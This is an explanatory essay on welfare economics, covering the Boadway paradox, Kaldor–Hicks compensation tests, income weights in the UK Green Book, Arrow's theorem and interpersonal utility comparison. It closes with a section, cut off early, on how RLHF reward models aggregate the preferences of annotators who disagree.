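A costs 3.449 times as much in y as in x. To be as well off in y as in x, a person who spends four fifths of their income on A needs 2.692 times the income (3.449^0.8), and a person who spends one fifth on it needs 1.281 times (3.449^0.2).

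After the move from x to y, Adam would need 0.385 × 2.692 = 1.036 at the new prices to be as well off as he was in x. He has 2.143, so his compensating variation is +1.107. Eve would need 1.154 × 1.281 = 1.478 and has only 0.714, so hers is −0.764. The total is about +0.34, so the move passes.

The move back from y to x is measured at the prices of x. Adam would need 2.143 ÷ 2.692 = 0.796 to be as well off as in y. He has 0.385 in x, so he loses 0.411. Eve would need 0.714 ÷ 1.281 = 0.558 and has 1.154, so she gains 0.596. The total is about +0.185, so the move back passes too.

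An official who followed the totals could shift income from Eve to Adam and back again forever, recording a net benefit every time. Yet the same goods are available in both states, and neither person wants to trade further in either, so both distributions are efficient and neither move passes the Kaldor test. Adding up equivalent variations gives the opposite contradiction. The totals are −0.185 for the move to y and −0.34 for the move back, so whichever state one starts in appears better.

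### Where the extra money comes from

The surplus of 0.34 does not correspond to any actual goods. If Adam and Eve each had just enough income in state y to be as well off as they were in x, both would buy less A and more B than they did in x, because A has become expensive. Together they would want 0.61 units of A and 1.39 units of B, but there is only one unit of B. Each person's compensating variation takes the prices in y as given. That is reasonable for a single shopper, but Adam and Eve are the whole market and cannot both switch to B without driving up its price.

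The same reasoning shows why the total is positive in both directions. At the prices in y, the goods that Adam and Eve had in x would together cost as much as the goods they have now, because the total quantities are the same. But each could be as well off as before for less than the cost of their old goods by buying more of whatever has become relatively cheap. Adam could save 0.10 and Eve 0.24, which add up to the total of 0.34. Savings from switching can never be negative.

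Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) generalised the result in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*. The total is never negative in any move from one efficient state to another, with or without production, and it is positive whenever relative prices change and people respond by substituting one good for another. The New Palgrave's article concludes that the inconsistency is "the rule, not the exception".

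The money total is a worse guide than the compensation test it is supposed to apply. Blackorby and Donaldson show that, where a government can make lump-sum transfers, a positive total is necessary but not sufficient for the gainers to be able to compensate the losers. A negative total therefore rules out full compensation, but a positive total doesn't establish that compensation is possible, even though officials treat it as a reason to go ahead.

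### When the total can be trusted

The money total is consistent in some special cases: when there is only one good, when relative prices are the same before and after the change, when people never substitute one good for another, or when everyone has the same tastes and spends the same share of income on each good, whatever their income. For example, if Eve, like Adam, spent four fifths of her income on A, shifting income from her to him would not change prices, and her loss would exactly cancel his gain.

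Blackorby and Donaldson found that reversals and cycles can be ruled out in general only if all households have almost identical preferences, of a type called quasi-homothetic. Roughly, people may differ in what they buy first, but everyone, rich or poor, must divide an extra pound between goods in the same proportions, which is not true of any real economy.

It is more realistic to assume that relative prices stay constant, as cost-benefit studies usually do, and the assumption does not have to be exactly true. If Adam's share of income rises only from 50 to 51 per cent, the sum of the compensating variations is still positive when it should be zero, but it is less than 1 per cent of Adam's gain, compared with 31 per cent in the original example. The error shrinks with the square of the price change, so, like Scitovsky reversals, it matters mainly for reforms that change prices a lot.

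*The Boadway Paradox Revisited* (Johansson and Kriström, 2022) argues that the paradox disappears if the analyst uses a "compensated equilibrium", roughly the prices at which people would trade if the compensation had actually been paid. The total for a pure redistribution is then zero, as it should be. This answers Boadway's objection, but the analyst has to calculate prices that cannot be observed, because the compensation is hypothetical.

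Another approach is to measure compensation in goods. After the move to y, Adam could give up at most 0.42 units of B and still be as well off as in x, while Eve would need an extra 0.85 units, so the move fails. Lozada studied measures of this kind, such as valuing apples in bananas, hoping that they might work better than money. He found that they produce cycles much like those from money measures, and that the choice of good as the unit matters. In one of his examples, two applications of the Kaldor test in a row support confiscating everything one person owns.

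### Whose pounds count for more?

Suppose prices don't change, so the total is consistent. A factory's smoke blows over a street where each household has an income of £80,000 a year, twice the national median. A taller chimney would carry the smoke to a street with the same number of households, each with an income of £20,000, half the median. Every household on both streets dislikes the smoke as much as losing 2 per cent of its income. Moving the smoke is therefore worth £1,600 to each household on the first street and costs each household on the second about £400. The taller chimney passes the test, with a net gain of about £1,200 for every pair of households.

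People on the second street mind smoke at least as much, but their loss counts for a quarter as much because they have a quarter of the money. Lozada gives the real example of "Cancer Alley", a polluted stretch of Louisiana between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. He argues that poor African-Americans live there because they lack wealth, and that calling what they would pay for clean air their "willingness" to pay suggests that they do not care about it.

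The rich person has £900, the poor person has £100, and each person's satisfaction equals the square root of their income. One more pound adds about 1/60 to the rich person's satisfaction and 1/20 to the poor person's, so an analyst who counts their pounds equally implicitly gives the rich person's satisfaction three times the weight. An economist who agrees with Robbins that nobody can compare the two satisfactions will reject the figure of three. But that economist has no grounds for adding the pounds one for one either, because this also sets a rate at which one person's gain offsets another's loss, just as adding Ann's and Ben's utilities did.

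The economist David Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, traces the problem to Alfred Marshall, Pigou's teacher at Cambridge. Marshall called a change an improvement if it was worth more in money to the gainers than to the losers. He knew that a pound might bring one person more utility than another, but thought that such differences would usually average out when a change affected many people. Friedman argues that the Kaldor–Hicks test still needs this assumption, though it seems to avoid it. The two tests nearly always agree, he says, because gainers can almost always compensate losers if and only if the money gains exceed the money losses. And because nobody pays the compensation, anyone who calls the change good has to make the same comparison as Marshall, though the Kaldor–Hicks version "just makes the fact less obvious."

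Boadway's result shows that the two tests agree less often than Friedman suggests when prices change a great deal, but this does not help Kaldor and Hicks. Friedman himself concludes that economists should accept comparisons of utility, since they cannot otherwise say whether abolishing a tariff or a minimum wage is good for the country. Marshall at least stated an assumption that one can check. He assumed that gainers and losers are both ordinary cross-sections of the population, so that differences between rich and poor average out. This assumption fails if, for example, the losers live on a poorer street than the gainers.

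Defenders of the unweighted total fall back on Kaldor's division between production and distribution, which, as Lozada notes, the American economist Arnold Harberger restated more explicitly in 1971. Blackorby and Donaldson reply that an efficiency measure independent of the distribution of income is "an idea that makes no sense in real-world economies". In the Adam and Eve example, the goods stay the same, but when Adam becomes the richer of the two, total income rises from 1.54 to 2.86 if measured in B and falls from 2.86 to 1.54 if measured in A. How much the goods are worth therefore depends on who has the money to buy them.

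That reply goes too far if it means that no one can identify waste. Hicks didn't need to know who would wear the cloth to show that his two regions were forgoing two bolts of it. But the reply is a good one to anyone who treats the money total as a fixed amount that politicians can then distribute as they like.

### Weights in official guidance

The alternative is to choose the weights openly. In the United Kingdom, the finance ministry publishes the rules that public bodies follow when they assess spending proposals, and HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) allows them to weight gains and losses by income. The premise is the one Pigou started from, the diminishing marginal utility of income. The weight for a group is

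(median income of the country ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

after an adjustment for the size and make-up of households. Applied to the smoke, the formula gives a weight of 2.46 to households with half the median income and 0.41 to households with twice the median. The loss of £400 becomes £985, the gain of £1,600 becomes £650, and the taller chimney fails.

Analysts do not have to use weights, but those who do must show the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones. Where the effects on different groups are small, a short description of them is enough. The Treasury also tells officials not to rely on any single measure of social value. They may approve a proposal whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs, because some benefits have no money value and because it matters who receives them. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) explains that regional leaders had complained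 for years that the guidance held back investment outside London and the south-east.

The Treasury does not apply the premise consistently. It advises that transfers of money, such as benefits and grants, do not in themselves make society better or worse off, because the recipient's gain equals the payer's loss. But with the weights above, a transfer of the kind Pigou described, moving £1 from a household with twice the median income to one with half the median, produces a net gain worth about £2.05.

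The exponent of 1.3 expresses how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. The Treasury needs a similar number to compare people today with the richer people it expects in the future. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting sets that number at 1.0, while listing published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.0, equal percentage losses count equally, so the two streets tie. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended 1.25 for both purposes and gave 1 to 1.5 as the plausible range. The Treasury said in June 2026 that it would consider the recommendations and reply formally.

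The Green Book describes 1.25 as an estimate, from international evidence, of how the marginal utility of income declines, which is a claim about how people feel. Freeman and Groom call the exponent in the weights "inequality aversion", a view about how much people's gains ought to count, and treat it as similar to that decline but distinct from it. Setting both at 1.25 is convenient for officials, but it hides the distinction that Robbins had blurred in his 1935 preface.

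Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to US federal agencies on analysing regulations. A 2023 revision allowed agencies to weight benefits and costs by income, and Edwards (2024) listed distributional analysis among the main changes. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn and the 2003 version restored. Under the 2003 version, agencies describe distributional effects separately from the main total. According to a White House list of memoranda, the budget office also rescinded and reinstated Circular A-94, its companion guidance on public spending, in April 2025.

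### Should analysts use weights?

The best argument for weights is that an analyst cannot avoid them. Leaving them out gives every pound a weight of one, and few people would defend that choice if they had to make it explicitly. An exponent of 0, which produces equal weights, therefore needs a defence as much as any other, though this argument does not establish that 1.3 is right.

The main argument against distributional weights is that they can justify very wasteful projects. Under the Treasury's formula, a scheme that takes £1 from a household with twice the median income passes if only 17p of it reaches a household with half the median. If taxes and benefits could deliver 70p, the scheme would be a bad way to help the poorer household. The objection is strong if the government would actually make that transfer instead. Otherwise, the transfer is as hypothetical as the compensation in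 Kaldor's test, and the poorer household gets nothing from it.

Others worry about who chooses the weights. The technical annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* quote the economist Deborah Lucas, who was writing about discount rates but extended her criticism to weights for different groups. She argued that anyone can check market prices, whereas weights are unobservable, and models that need them hand part of the decision to "analysts that have limited accountability". The range of plausible exponents, from 1 to 1.5, supports her, since it makes a pound to a household with half the median income worth anywhere from four to eight times as much as a pound to one with twice the median. But using market prices without weights also determines whose losses count most, and nobody has to answer for that choice. Publishing both the weighted and unweighted totals, as the Treasury requires,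 at least shows ministers when the decision depends on the weights.

Hammond (1990), building on work by Martin Feldstein and Harvey Rosen, proposed a more refined method, which measures a policy by the equal payment to everybody that would raise social welfare by the same amount. This gives a single figure in money and avoids treating a rich person's pound as the standard. But to calculate it, one must still first decide how social welfare depends on each person's welfare.

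Weighting the gains and losses doesn't resolve Boadway's paradox either. Give Adam's pounds a weight of 1 and Eve's a weight of w. The move from x to y passes if Adam's gain of 1.107 is more than Eve's weighted loss of 0.764w, and the move back passes if Eve's weighted gain of 0.596w is more than Adam's loss of 0.411. Both moves pass for every w between about 0.69 and 1.45. The verdicts are consistent only if w is outside that range, where it favours one person strongly enough to determine which of them should be rich.

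## What must be known about people to rank outcomes on which they disagree?

The weights in the Green Book express a view about whose gains matter most, and the Treasury publishes the formula behind them. Abram Bergson, an American economist, had suggested something similar for the whole of welfare economics in 1938. He wanted economists to write down their value judgements first and then work out what follows from them. Samuelson developed the idea in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). The Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function ranks outcomes by the number

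W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ)

where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the n members of society. Whoever uses the function has to choose W. They can add the utilities, multiply them or take the lowest, and they normally choose a W that ranks every Pareto improvement as better.

A function of this kind can rank any two outcomes, including the efficient distributions that the Kaldor and Hicks tests could not rank. It also rules out reversals and cycles, because it gives each outcome a number and ranks outcomes by those numbers. But someone has to choose the shape of W. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible", and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) conclude in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* that the function was useless for policy decisions because its shape was left open.

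### Comparing what people have

Bergson and Samuelson held that the utilities in W need only be ordinal. In their view, the ranking of outcomes comes first and the utilities are only a convenient way of writing it down, so anyone who relabels Ben's utilities must change W to match. Cubing Ben's utilities reversed the ranking in the first example with Ann and Ben because the numbers were still added as before. If W adds the original numbers, the new W must take the cube root of Ben's new numbers before adding, which keeps the ranking the same.

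They were slow to show that a reasonable W could be built from preferences alone. Samuelson sketched an example in 1977, and Fleurbaey and Mongin work out a similar one. The method is to choose a reference bundle of goods, find the fraction of it that each person would like exactly as much as what they have, and judge each distribution by the lowest fraction.

In the example where Ann and Ben both rank bundles by multiplying loaves by eggs, let the reference bundle be ten loaves and ten eggs. Before the bread reform, each had five loaves and five eggs, half the reference bundle. After it, Ben had five loaves and two eggs, which he likes as much as 3.16 of each, or 32 per cent of the reference bundle. Under the rule, the reform as it stands is therefore worse than no reform. If they shared all the goods available after the reform equally, both would be at 63 per cent, so the reform with equal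 shares is better than no reform. Relabelling anyone's utilities doesn't change these rankings, because the rule uses only information about which bundles each person likes equally.

When tastes differ, the ranking can depend on the choice of reference bundle. In the earlier example, Ann prefers bread and Ben prefers eggs. In the old state, she has four loaves and one egg, and he has eight of each. In the new state, she has eight of each, and he has one loaf and four eggs. If the reference bundle is two loaves and one egg, Ann's old share is worth 1.6 bundles to her and Ben's new share is worth 2 bundles to him, so the rule ranks the new state higher. If the bundle is one loaf and two eggs, Ann's old share is worth 2 bundles to her and Ben's new share is worth 1.6 to him, so the rule ranks the old state higher. The rule doesn't compare Ann's satisfaction with Ben's, but it still compares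 the values of their shares in bundles, and the choice of bundle determines which of them counts as worse off.

### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow asked a more general question. He wanted to know whether any fixed procedure could turn people's preference orders into a social ranking, whatever those preferences happened to be. In his 1950 paper, and in the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* a year later, he set five conditions:

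1. The procedure produces a complete and transitive ranking for a wide range of possible preferences.
2. If an outcome moves up in some people's orders and down in nobody's, it does not lose its place above any other outcome in the social ranking.
3. The social ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. No social ranking of two outcomes is fixed in advance, whatever people want.
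5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions if there are at least three outcomes and people may rank them in any order. The proof for two people is short. Conditions 2, 3 and 4 together imply that society prefers whatever both people prefer. Suppose Ann prefers x to y, Ben prefers y to x, and society sides with Ann. By independence, it must side with her whenever they disagree in this way about x and y.

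Suppose there is a third outcome, z, and Ann's order is x, y, z while Ben's is y, z, x. Society prefers x to y because it sides with Ann on that pair, and y to z because both of them do, so by transitivity it prefers x to z. But Ben prefers z to x, so Ann has won a second disagreement. Repeating the step with other orders shows that she wins on every pair, which makes her a dictator.

The only remaining option is for society to be indifferent whenever Ann and Ben disagree. Suppose Ann ranks three outcomes x, y, z, from best to worst, and Ben ranks them z, x, y. Society then prefers x to y, because both do, and is indifferent between y and z, because they disagree. It must therefore prefer x to z. But Ann and Ben also disagree about x and z, so society must be indifferent between them. This contradiction rules out the last possible procedure.

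The proof depends on preference orders carrying no information about how much is at stake. Ann might have won the first disagreement because x would save her life, while Ben only slightly preferred y. But a procedure that uses only preference orders must also follow her preference when she hardly cares and Ben's life is at risk. Arrow restated the theorem as saying that, if we exclude interpersonal comparisons of utility, the only satisfactory ways of getting from individual tastes to social preferences are "either imposed or dictatorial".

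### Must society ignore the other options?

Independence is the condition that people most often break in practice. Arrow's example is a club election with four candidates, in which a first choice earns 4 points, a second 3, a third 2 and a last 1. Two members rank them x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y withdraws and the members score the remaining three candidates 3, 2 and 1, x and z tie on 7, even though every member preferred x to y.

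The reference-bundle rule breaks independence too. It ranks two distributions of bread and eggs by using people's preferences about fractions of a bundle that nobody is offering. Arrow considered a similar case in which people had agreed to give wine-lovers more wine and less bread, and then all the wine was destroyed. He thought the wine-lovers had no claim to extra bread, because tastes for unavailable goods should not affect the choice among available ones. This is reasonable for wine, but less so for a reference bundle, which is used to measure how well off people are, not to compensate them for disappointment.

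In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng argued that a Bergson–Samuelson function must either compare utilities or be dictatorial, as did Robert Parks in a separate paper. All three assumed neutrality, which requires society to treat two choices alike if the same people are on the same sides in both. Suppose a loaf could be moved from Ann to Ben, either when Ann has ten loaves and Ben has none or when Ann has two and Ben has nine. Ann opposes the move and Ben favours it in both cases, so neutrality requires the same verdict. Samuelson called the assumption gratuitous, and anyone who thinks the verdict should depend on how much bread each person has will agree with him.

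Fleurbaey and Mongin agree with Samuelson that economists need not choose between comparing utilities and dictatorship. They are right about the logic, but their example still requires information beyond people's preferences between the two outcomes, and a judgement about how to use it.

### A consistent Kaldor test

If a social ranking requires that much information about people, it seems odd that the Kaldor test could ever do without it. In *The Kaldor compensation test and rational choice*, Bossert (1996) found that the test's consistency is closely related to whether a single ranking could explain how society chooses among the utilities available to it.

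Coleman's example of Mr 1 and Ms 2 shows the connection. Before the project, the actual utilities were 4 for him and 2 for her, though the same goods could have given them 2 and 5. After it, the actual utilities were 2 and 4, though the goods could have given them 5 and 2. Suppose a government chose both actual distributions because it thought them the best available. It would then have to hold all of the following:

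- (4, 2) is at least as good as (2, 5), because it chose the first when it could have had the second.
- (2, 5) is better than (2, 4), because Ms 2 gains and nobody loses.
- (2, 4) is at least as good as (5, 2), because it chose the first when it could have had the second.
- (5, 2) is better than (4, 2), because Mr 1 gains and nobody loses.

Together these make (4, 2) better than itself. The reversal arises because the government favoured Mr 1 with one set of goods and Ms 2 with the other, which no single ranking can justify. A government with a consistent ranking could compare the two states directly and would not need the test. Bossert concludes that anyone who wants to apply the Kaldor test consistently has to accept the information assumptions behind some social ordering, the same assumptions the test was meant to spare economists.

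### Levels and units

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist, worked out in 1970 what each kind of information makes possible. He started with people's utilities instead of their preference orders, and asked which changes to the utility numbers should leave the social ranking unchanged. If two sets of numbers contain the same information, a rule must rank outcomes the same way with either. The table applies this requirement to rules that meet Arrow's other conditions and depend only on utilities. Maximin, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person.

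| What we can compare between people | Relabelling that must not change the ranking | Rules it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate one for each person | Dictatorship |
| Levels | Any order-preserving one, the same for everyone | Maximin, among others |
| Units | Multiply everyone's utilities by the same number, then add a separate constant for each person | The utilitarian sum, with or without weights |
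| Levels and units | Multiply everyone's utilities by the same number and add the same constant | Maximin, the sum, and mixtures such as the average plus half the lowest |

Suppose one policy gives Ann a utility of 9 and Ben 0, and another gives them 4 each. The first policy has the higher sum, 9 to 8, but maximin ranks the second higher. If we can compare only levels, we may replace everybody's utilities with their square roots. The sums become 3 and 4, which reverses the ranking by sum, but maximin still ranks the second policy higher. If we can compare only units, we may add 10 to Ben's utilities. The sums become 19 and 18, which leaves the ranking by sum unchanged, but the lowest utilities become 9 and 4, so maximin now ranks the first policy higher.

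Measuring each person's utility more precisely does not help if one person's utility cannot be compared with another's. Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when utility is cardinal but not comparable between people. Boadway and Bruce (1984), in *Social Welfare Orderings*, also stress that without comparability the possibilities remain extremely limited, however measurable utility is.

Ranking outcomes by the product of people's utilities is a partial exception, because it doesn't require an exchange rate between Ann's units and Ben's. Tripling Ben's utilities triples the product for every outcome, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But adding 10 to his utilities can change the ranking, so someone has to decide what counts as zero for each person. A natural choice is what each would have if they failed to agree, but this favours whoever would do better without an agreement.

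Roberts (2006) argues that even when levels and differences are both comparable, as in the last row of the table, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues. For example, they cannot give priority to anyone whose utility is below 10, as a government might want, because doubling everyone's utility numbers would lift some people over that line without making them any better off.

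### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities, the best-known one, relies on choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s how such choices can make utility cardinal. Suppose Ann prefers P to Q and Q to R, and we assign P a utility of 1 and R a utility of 0. If she likes Q for certain exactly as much as a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of P and a 10 per cent chance of R, then Q has a utility of 0.9. As long as her choices are consistent in certain ways, she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

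Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 makes three assumptions. Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, society's preferences are too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. It follows that society ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The third assumption makes social utility depend only on individual utilities. If we toss a fair coin between two outcomes, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes. Society's utility for the toss must likewise be halfway between its utilities for the outcomes. A rule for combining individual utilities that meets this requirement for every pair of outcomes has to be a weighted sum.

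The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Ann's utilities of 1 for P and 0 for R were arbitrary, and we could have used 3 and 0 instead. If we also divided her weight by 3, the social ranking would be the same. So the theorem shows that a society that meets the assumptions acts as if it had an exchange rate between Ann's units and Ben's, but not what that rate should be.

The assumptions are also open to dispute. If one dose of a medicine could save either Ann or Ben, and saving one is as good as saving the other, the theorem implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society might reasonably prefer the coin toss, which many people think is fairer.

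### Where could an exchange rate come from?

Little thought that observation could supply comparisons. Others have tried to derive them from ignorance, imagination or the limits of perception.

According to the History of Economic Thought Website, Abba Lerner, an economist trained at the London School of Economics, argued in 1944 that because we do not know who has the greater capacity for satisfaction, we should treat every possibility as equally likely. Suppose two people share £1,000. Each person's satisfaction is proportional to the square root of their income, but one gets three times as much satisfaction from any income as the other. If they have £900 and £100, total satisfaction is 100 when the richer person has the greater capacity and 60 when the poorer one does, an average of 80. If they have £500 each, the total is about 89 in both cases. Lerner concluded that anyone who wants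 to maximise total satisfaction should divide income equally.

Milton Friedman replied in 1947 that Lerner's argument depended entirely on our ignorance of people's capacities for enjoyment. If we learned who had the greater capacity, the same reasoning would require giving that person more. Friedman imagined finding a hundred Americans so efficient at enjoying themselves that maximising the total would mean giving them vast incomes, and doubted that Lerner would accept this. If nobody could discover such capacities even in principle, then the concept was empty. Friedman's objection suggests that egalitarians have another reason for their view, though it does not refute Lerner's calculation.

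Averaging over possible exchange rates between people's units of utility is also unreliable, because the result can depend on whose unit is used. Suppose a policy raises Ann's utility by one of her units and lowers Ben's by one of his, and his unit is equally likely to be worth three of hers or a third of one. In Ann's units, Ben's loss averages 1.67 and her gain is 1, so the policy looks harmful. In Ben's units, her gain averages 1.67 and his loss is 1, so it looks beneficial. Lerner avoids this problem only by assuming that satisfaction already has a common unit.

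Harsanyi suggested imagining changing places. An impartial observer is given an equal chance of becoming any member of a society, with that person's tastes and circumstances, and chooses the society that offers the best prospects. This choice requires deciding whether being Ann with her tastes is better than being Ben with his, and by how much. Harsanyi thought that observers who fully understood what shapes people's preferences would agree. But someone could know why Ann loves opera without knowing how much an evening of it is worth to her compared with what a football match is worth to Ben. Robbins's high-caste visitor could imagine changing places in good faith and still believe that his own caste gets ten times as much from its income.

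Another possible unit is Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increase in pleasure. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng tries to derive this unit rather than assume it. His main premise is that a change is good for society if at least half the population notices an improvement and nobody else notices a loss. Taking this to the limit, he concludes that society is no better or worse off if half the population gains a step just too small to notice and the other half loses one.

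The argument can be made with four people, A, B, C and D. First, A and B each gain a step, and C and D each lose one. Then A and C each gain a step, and B and D each lose one. A has now gained two steps, D has lost two, and B and C are back where they started. Neither change affected social welfare, so A's two-step gain must count for as much as D's two-step loss. The same holds for any two people, so social welfare is the unweighted sum of everybody's steps.

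The weakness of Ng's premise is that it applies to any half of the population, however keen or dull their senses, and so assumes what Edgeworth had stipulated, that one person's barely noticeable step matters as much as another's. This gives extra weight to people with finer perception. Ng would accept that, but anyone who doubts that they should have it has reason to reject his premise.

### Giving everyone the same range

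A simpler method rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then adds the scores. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended a version of this in 1999, called relative utilitarianism. It takes account of strength of preference, and nobody can gain influence by multiplying all their utilities by ten.

But the result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose two people prefer P to Q and a third prefers Q to P. With only two options, each person's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so P wins by 2 to 1. Now add a third option, R.

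| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third person | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Q now wins by 2.8 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about P and Q and nobody ranks R first. R is so bad for the first two people that the difference between P and Q takes up only a tenth of their range. The third person's range is unchanged, because P is still their worst option.

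The first two people's scores show only that they care much less about the difference between P and Q than about avoiding R. They might care about that difference as much as the third person does and regard R as a catastrophe. So the scores don't establish that R has revealed how little the first two people care about the difference, as a defender of this result might say. Anyone who draws up the list could also add a dreadful option to reduce the influence of the people who dread it over the choice between the other options.

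Rescaling each person's scores to the same variance, or spread around that person's average, does not solve this. In the example, Q still wins easily once R is on the list. The result also depends on how many near-copies of an option are on the list, because each copy changes the spread.

Fixing one permanent list of possible outcomes would stop R from being added or removed, but somebody would have to choose the list, and that choice would help to set the exchange rates. There would also be no reason to think that the distance from worst to best is equally large for everyone. The rule gives the same range to a person who is mildly content with any outcome as to one for whom the outcomes are a matter of life and death. It is easier to defend as a way of giving people equal influence, like one vote each, than as a measure of what they stand to gain or lose.

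### A common unit without reading minds

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (August 2026), Caradonna and Raines instead ask when a planner can consistently treat several people's utilities as being in the same unit. They do not claim to measure what people feel.

Their unit is a way of changing outcomes by degrees. Write φₜ(x) for the outcome x after adding t units of something. That might be a physical good, but it might also be a proportional increase in everything or a shift in probabilities. Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding s units and then t must have the same effect as adding s + t at once. This is a unit for a person's utility u if, for every outcome x and every feasible amount t,

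u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t.

Each added unit φ then raises that person's utility by exactly one, whatever the starting point. Under this definition, a group's utilities are interpersonally comparable if the same φ is a unit for everyone in the group. Money is such a unit if everyone values an extra £1 equally, whatever else they have.

Some utilities fail this test. If two people have identical preferences but one person's utilities are the cubes of the other's, no change can raise both at the same steady rate. No common unit exists if every change that one person likes is bad for someone else, because no change can then raise everybody's utility. Caradonna and Raines show that, for reasonably well-behaved utilities, a common unit exists if, at every outcome, some small change would raise everybody's utility at the same rate.

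Their main theorem on aggregation concerns a planner who ranks outcomes for groups with comparable utilities. If the planner uses differences in utility but not levels, meets Arrow's independence condition, approves every Pareto improvement and ignores people's names, then the planner must rank outcomes by the unweighted sum of utilities. Sen had already allowed sums in his table when units are comparable, and earlier theorems had singled out the unweighted sum under similar conditions. They add a test of whether treating the units as comparable is justified.

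Utilities measured in money can still lack a common unit in the paper's sense. The paper considers three households with different tastes for two goods, and measures each household's utility by the income that would make it equally well off at a fixed set of prices. At one bundle, for any small change, six times the first household's gain, minus nine times the second's, plus four times the third's, is always zero. If a change raised all three figures by £1, this sum would be 6 − 9 + 4 = 1. So no such change exists, and the three figures have no common unit.

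This matters when a government chooses which good to tax. In the paper's example, a tax on either good would raise the same revenue. Adding up the money measures gives a loss of 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, so the government should tax the second. The logarithms of the same measures do have a common unit, a proportional increase in both goods. Adding those up gives losses of 0.65 and 0.88, so the government should tax the first instead. But the logarithms count equal percentage losses equally, so a pound lost by a household with twice the income counts half as much. An economist who objects to that weighting will not be persuaded by the common unit.

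The definition also rules out little when people care only about their own separate shares of goods, because almost any set of utilities then passes the test, including sets that imply opposite policies. We can always raise Ann's utility by one by giving her a little more bread, raise Ben's by one in the same way, and call the combined change a unit. If we triple Ben's utilities, we can still construct a unit by giving him less bread.

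Where people are choosing among shared outcomes, the test rules out more but still leaves important choices open. For gambles, Caradonna and Raines show that different common units lead to Harsanyi's weighted sum, the equal-range rule or the product of utilities. The weights in Harsanyi's sum are not fixed, because many shifts in probability can serve as the unit.

The three people choosing between P, Q and R show how much this matters. With only P and Q available, they have no common unit, because shifting probability towards either option displeases someone. Once R is available, shifting probability from R to Q pleases all three, raising the first two people's scores by 0.9 and the third's by 0.5. If each person's gain from that shift counts as one unit, the first two prefer P to Q by 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11 each, and the third prefers Q to P by 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so Q wins easily.

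In a different shift, 85 per cent of the probability that goes to Q comes from P and 15 per cent from R. This also pleases everyone, but it raises the first two people's scores by only 0.05 each and the third's by 0.925. If each person's gain from this shift counts as one unit, the first two each prefer P by 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2 and the third prefers Q by 1 ÷ 0.925 = 1.08, so P wins by 4 to 1.08. Both units satisfy the definition, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between them requires further economic or normative considerations.

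## What does a reward model trained on many people's choices add up?

Developers of AI language models also have to settle on a unit when they train one model on the preferences of people who disagree. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask many people to choose between pairs of responses, fit one score to all the choices, and train the model to produce responses with high scores. Because the score ranks responses on which people disagree, fitting it involves weighing one person's gain against another's loss, even though nobody involved sets out to do so.

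### From choices to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and then to imitate good answers that people have written. Ideal answers are expensive to write, while comparing two answers is much easier, so the developer next has people, called annotators, compare or rate a model's responses to supply training data. In one example from a public dataset, the question was who is president of South Africa. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

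From such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives each response one score. It is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of choosing one response over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

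If A and B have the same score, the chance of choosing A is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to 88 per cent and a lead of 5 to 99.3 per cent. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of

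log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

Everybody's comparisons go into the same sum, as if one person had made them all. The result is the pooled reward.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to maximise

average score of its responses − λ × KL(new model, old model)

The second term is a penalty for changing the model too much. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the old model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ideal training would multiply the old probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and rescale the results so they add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula linking choices to scores.

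### Sixty against forty

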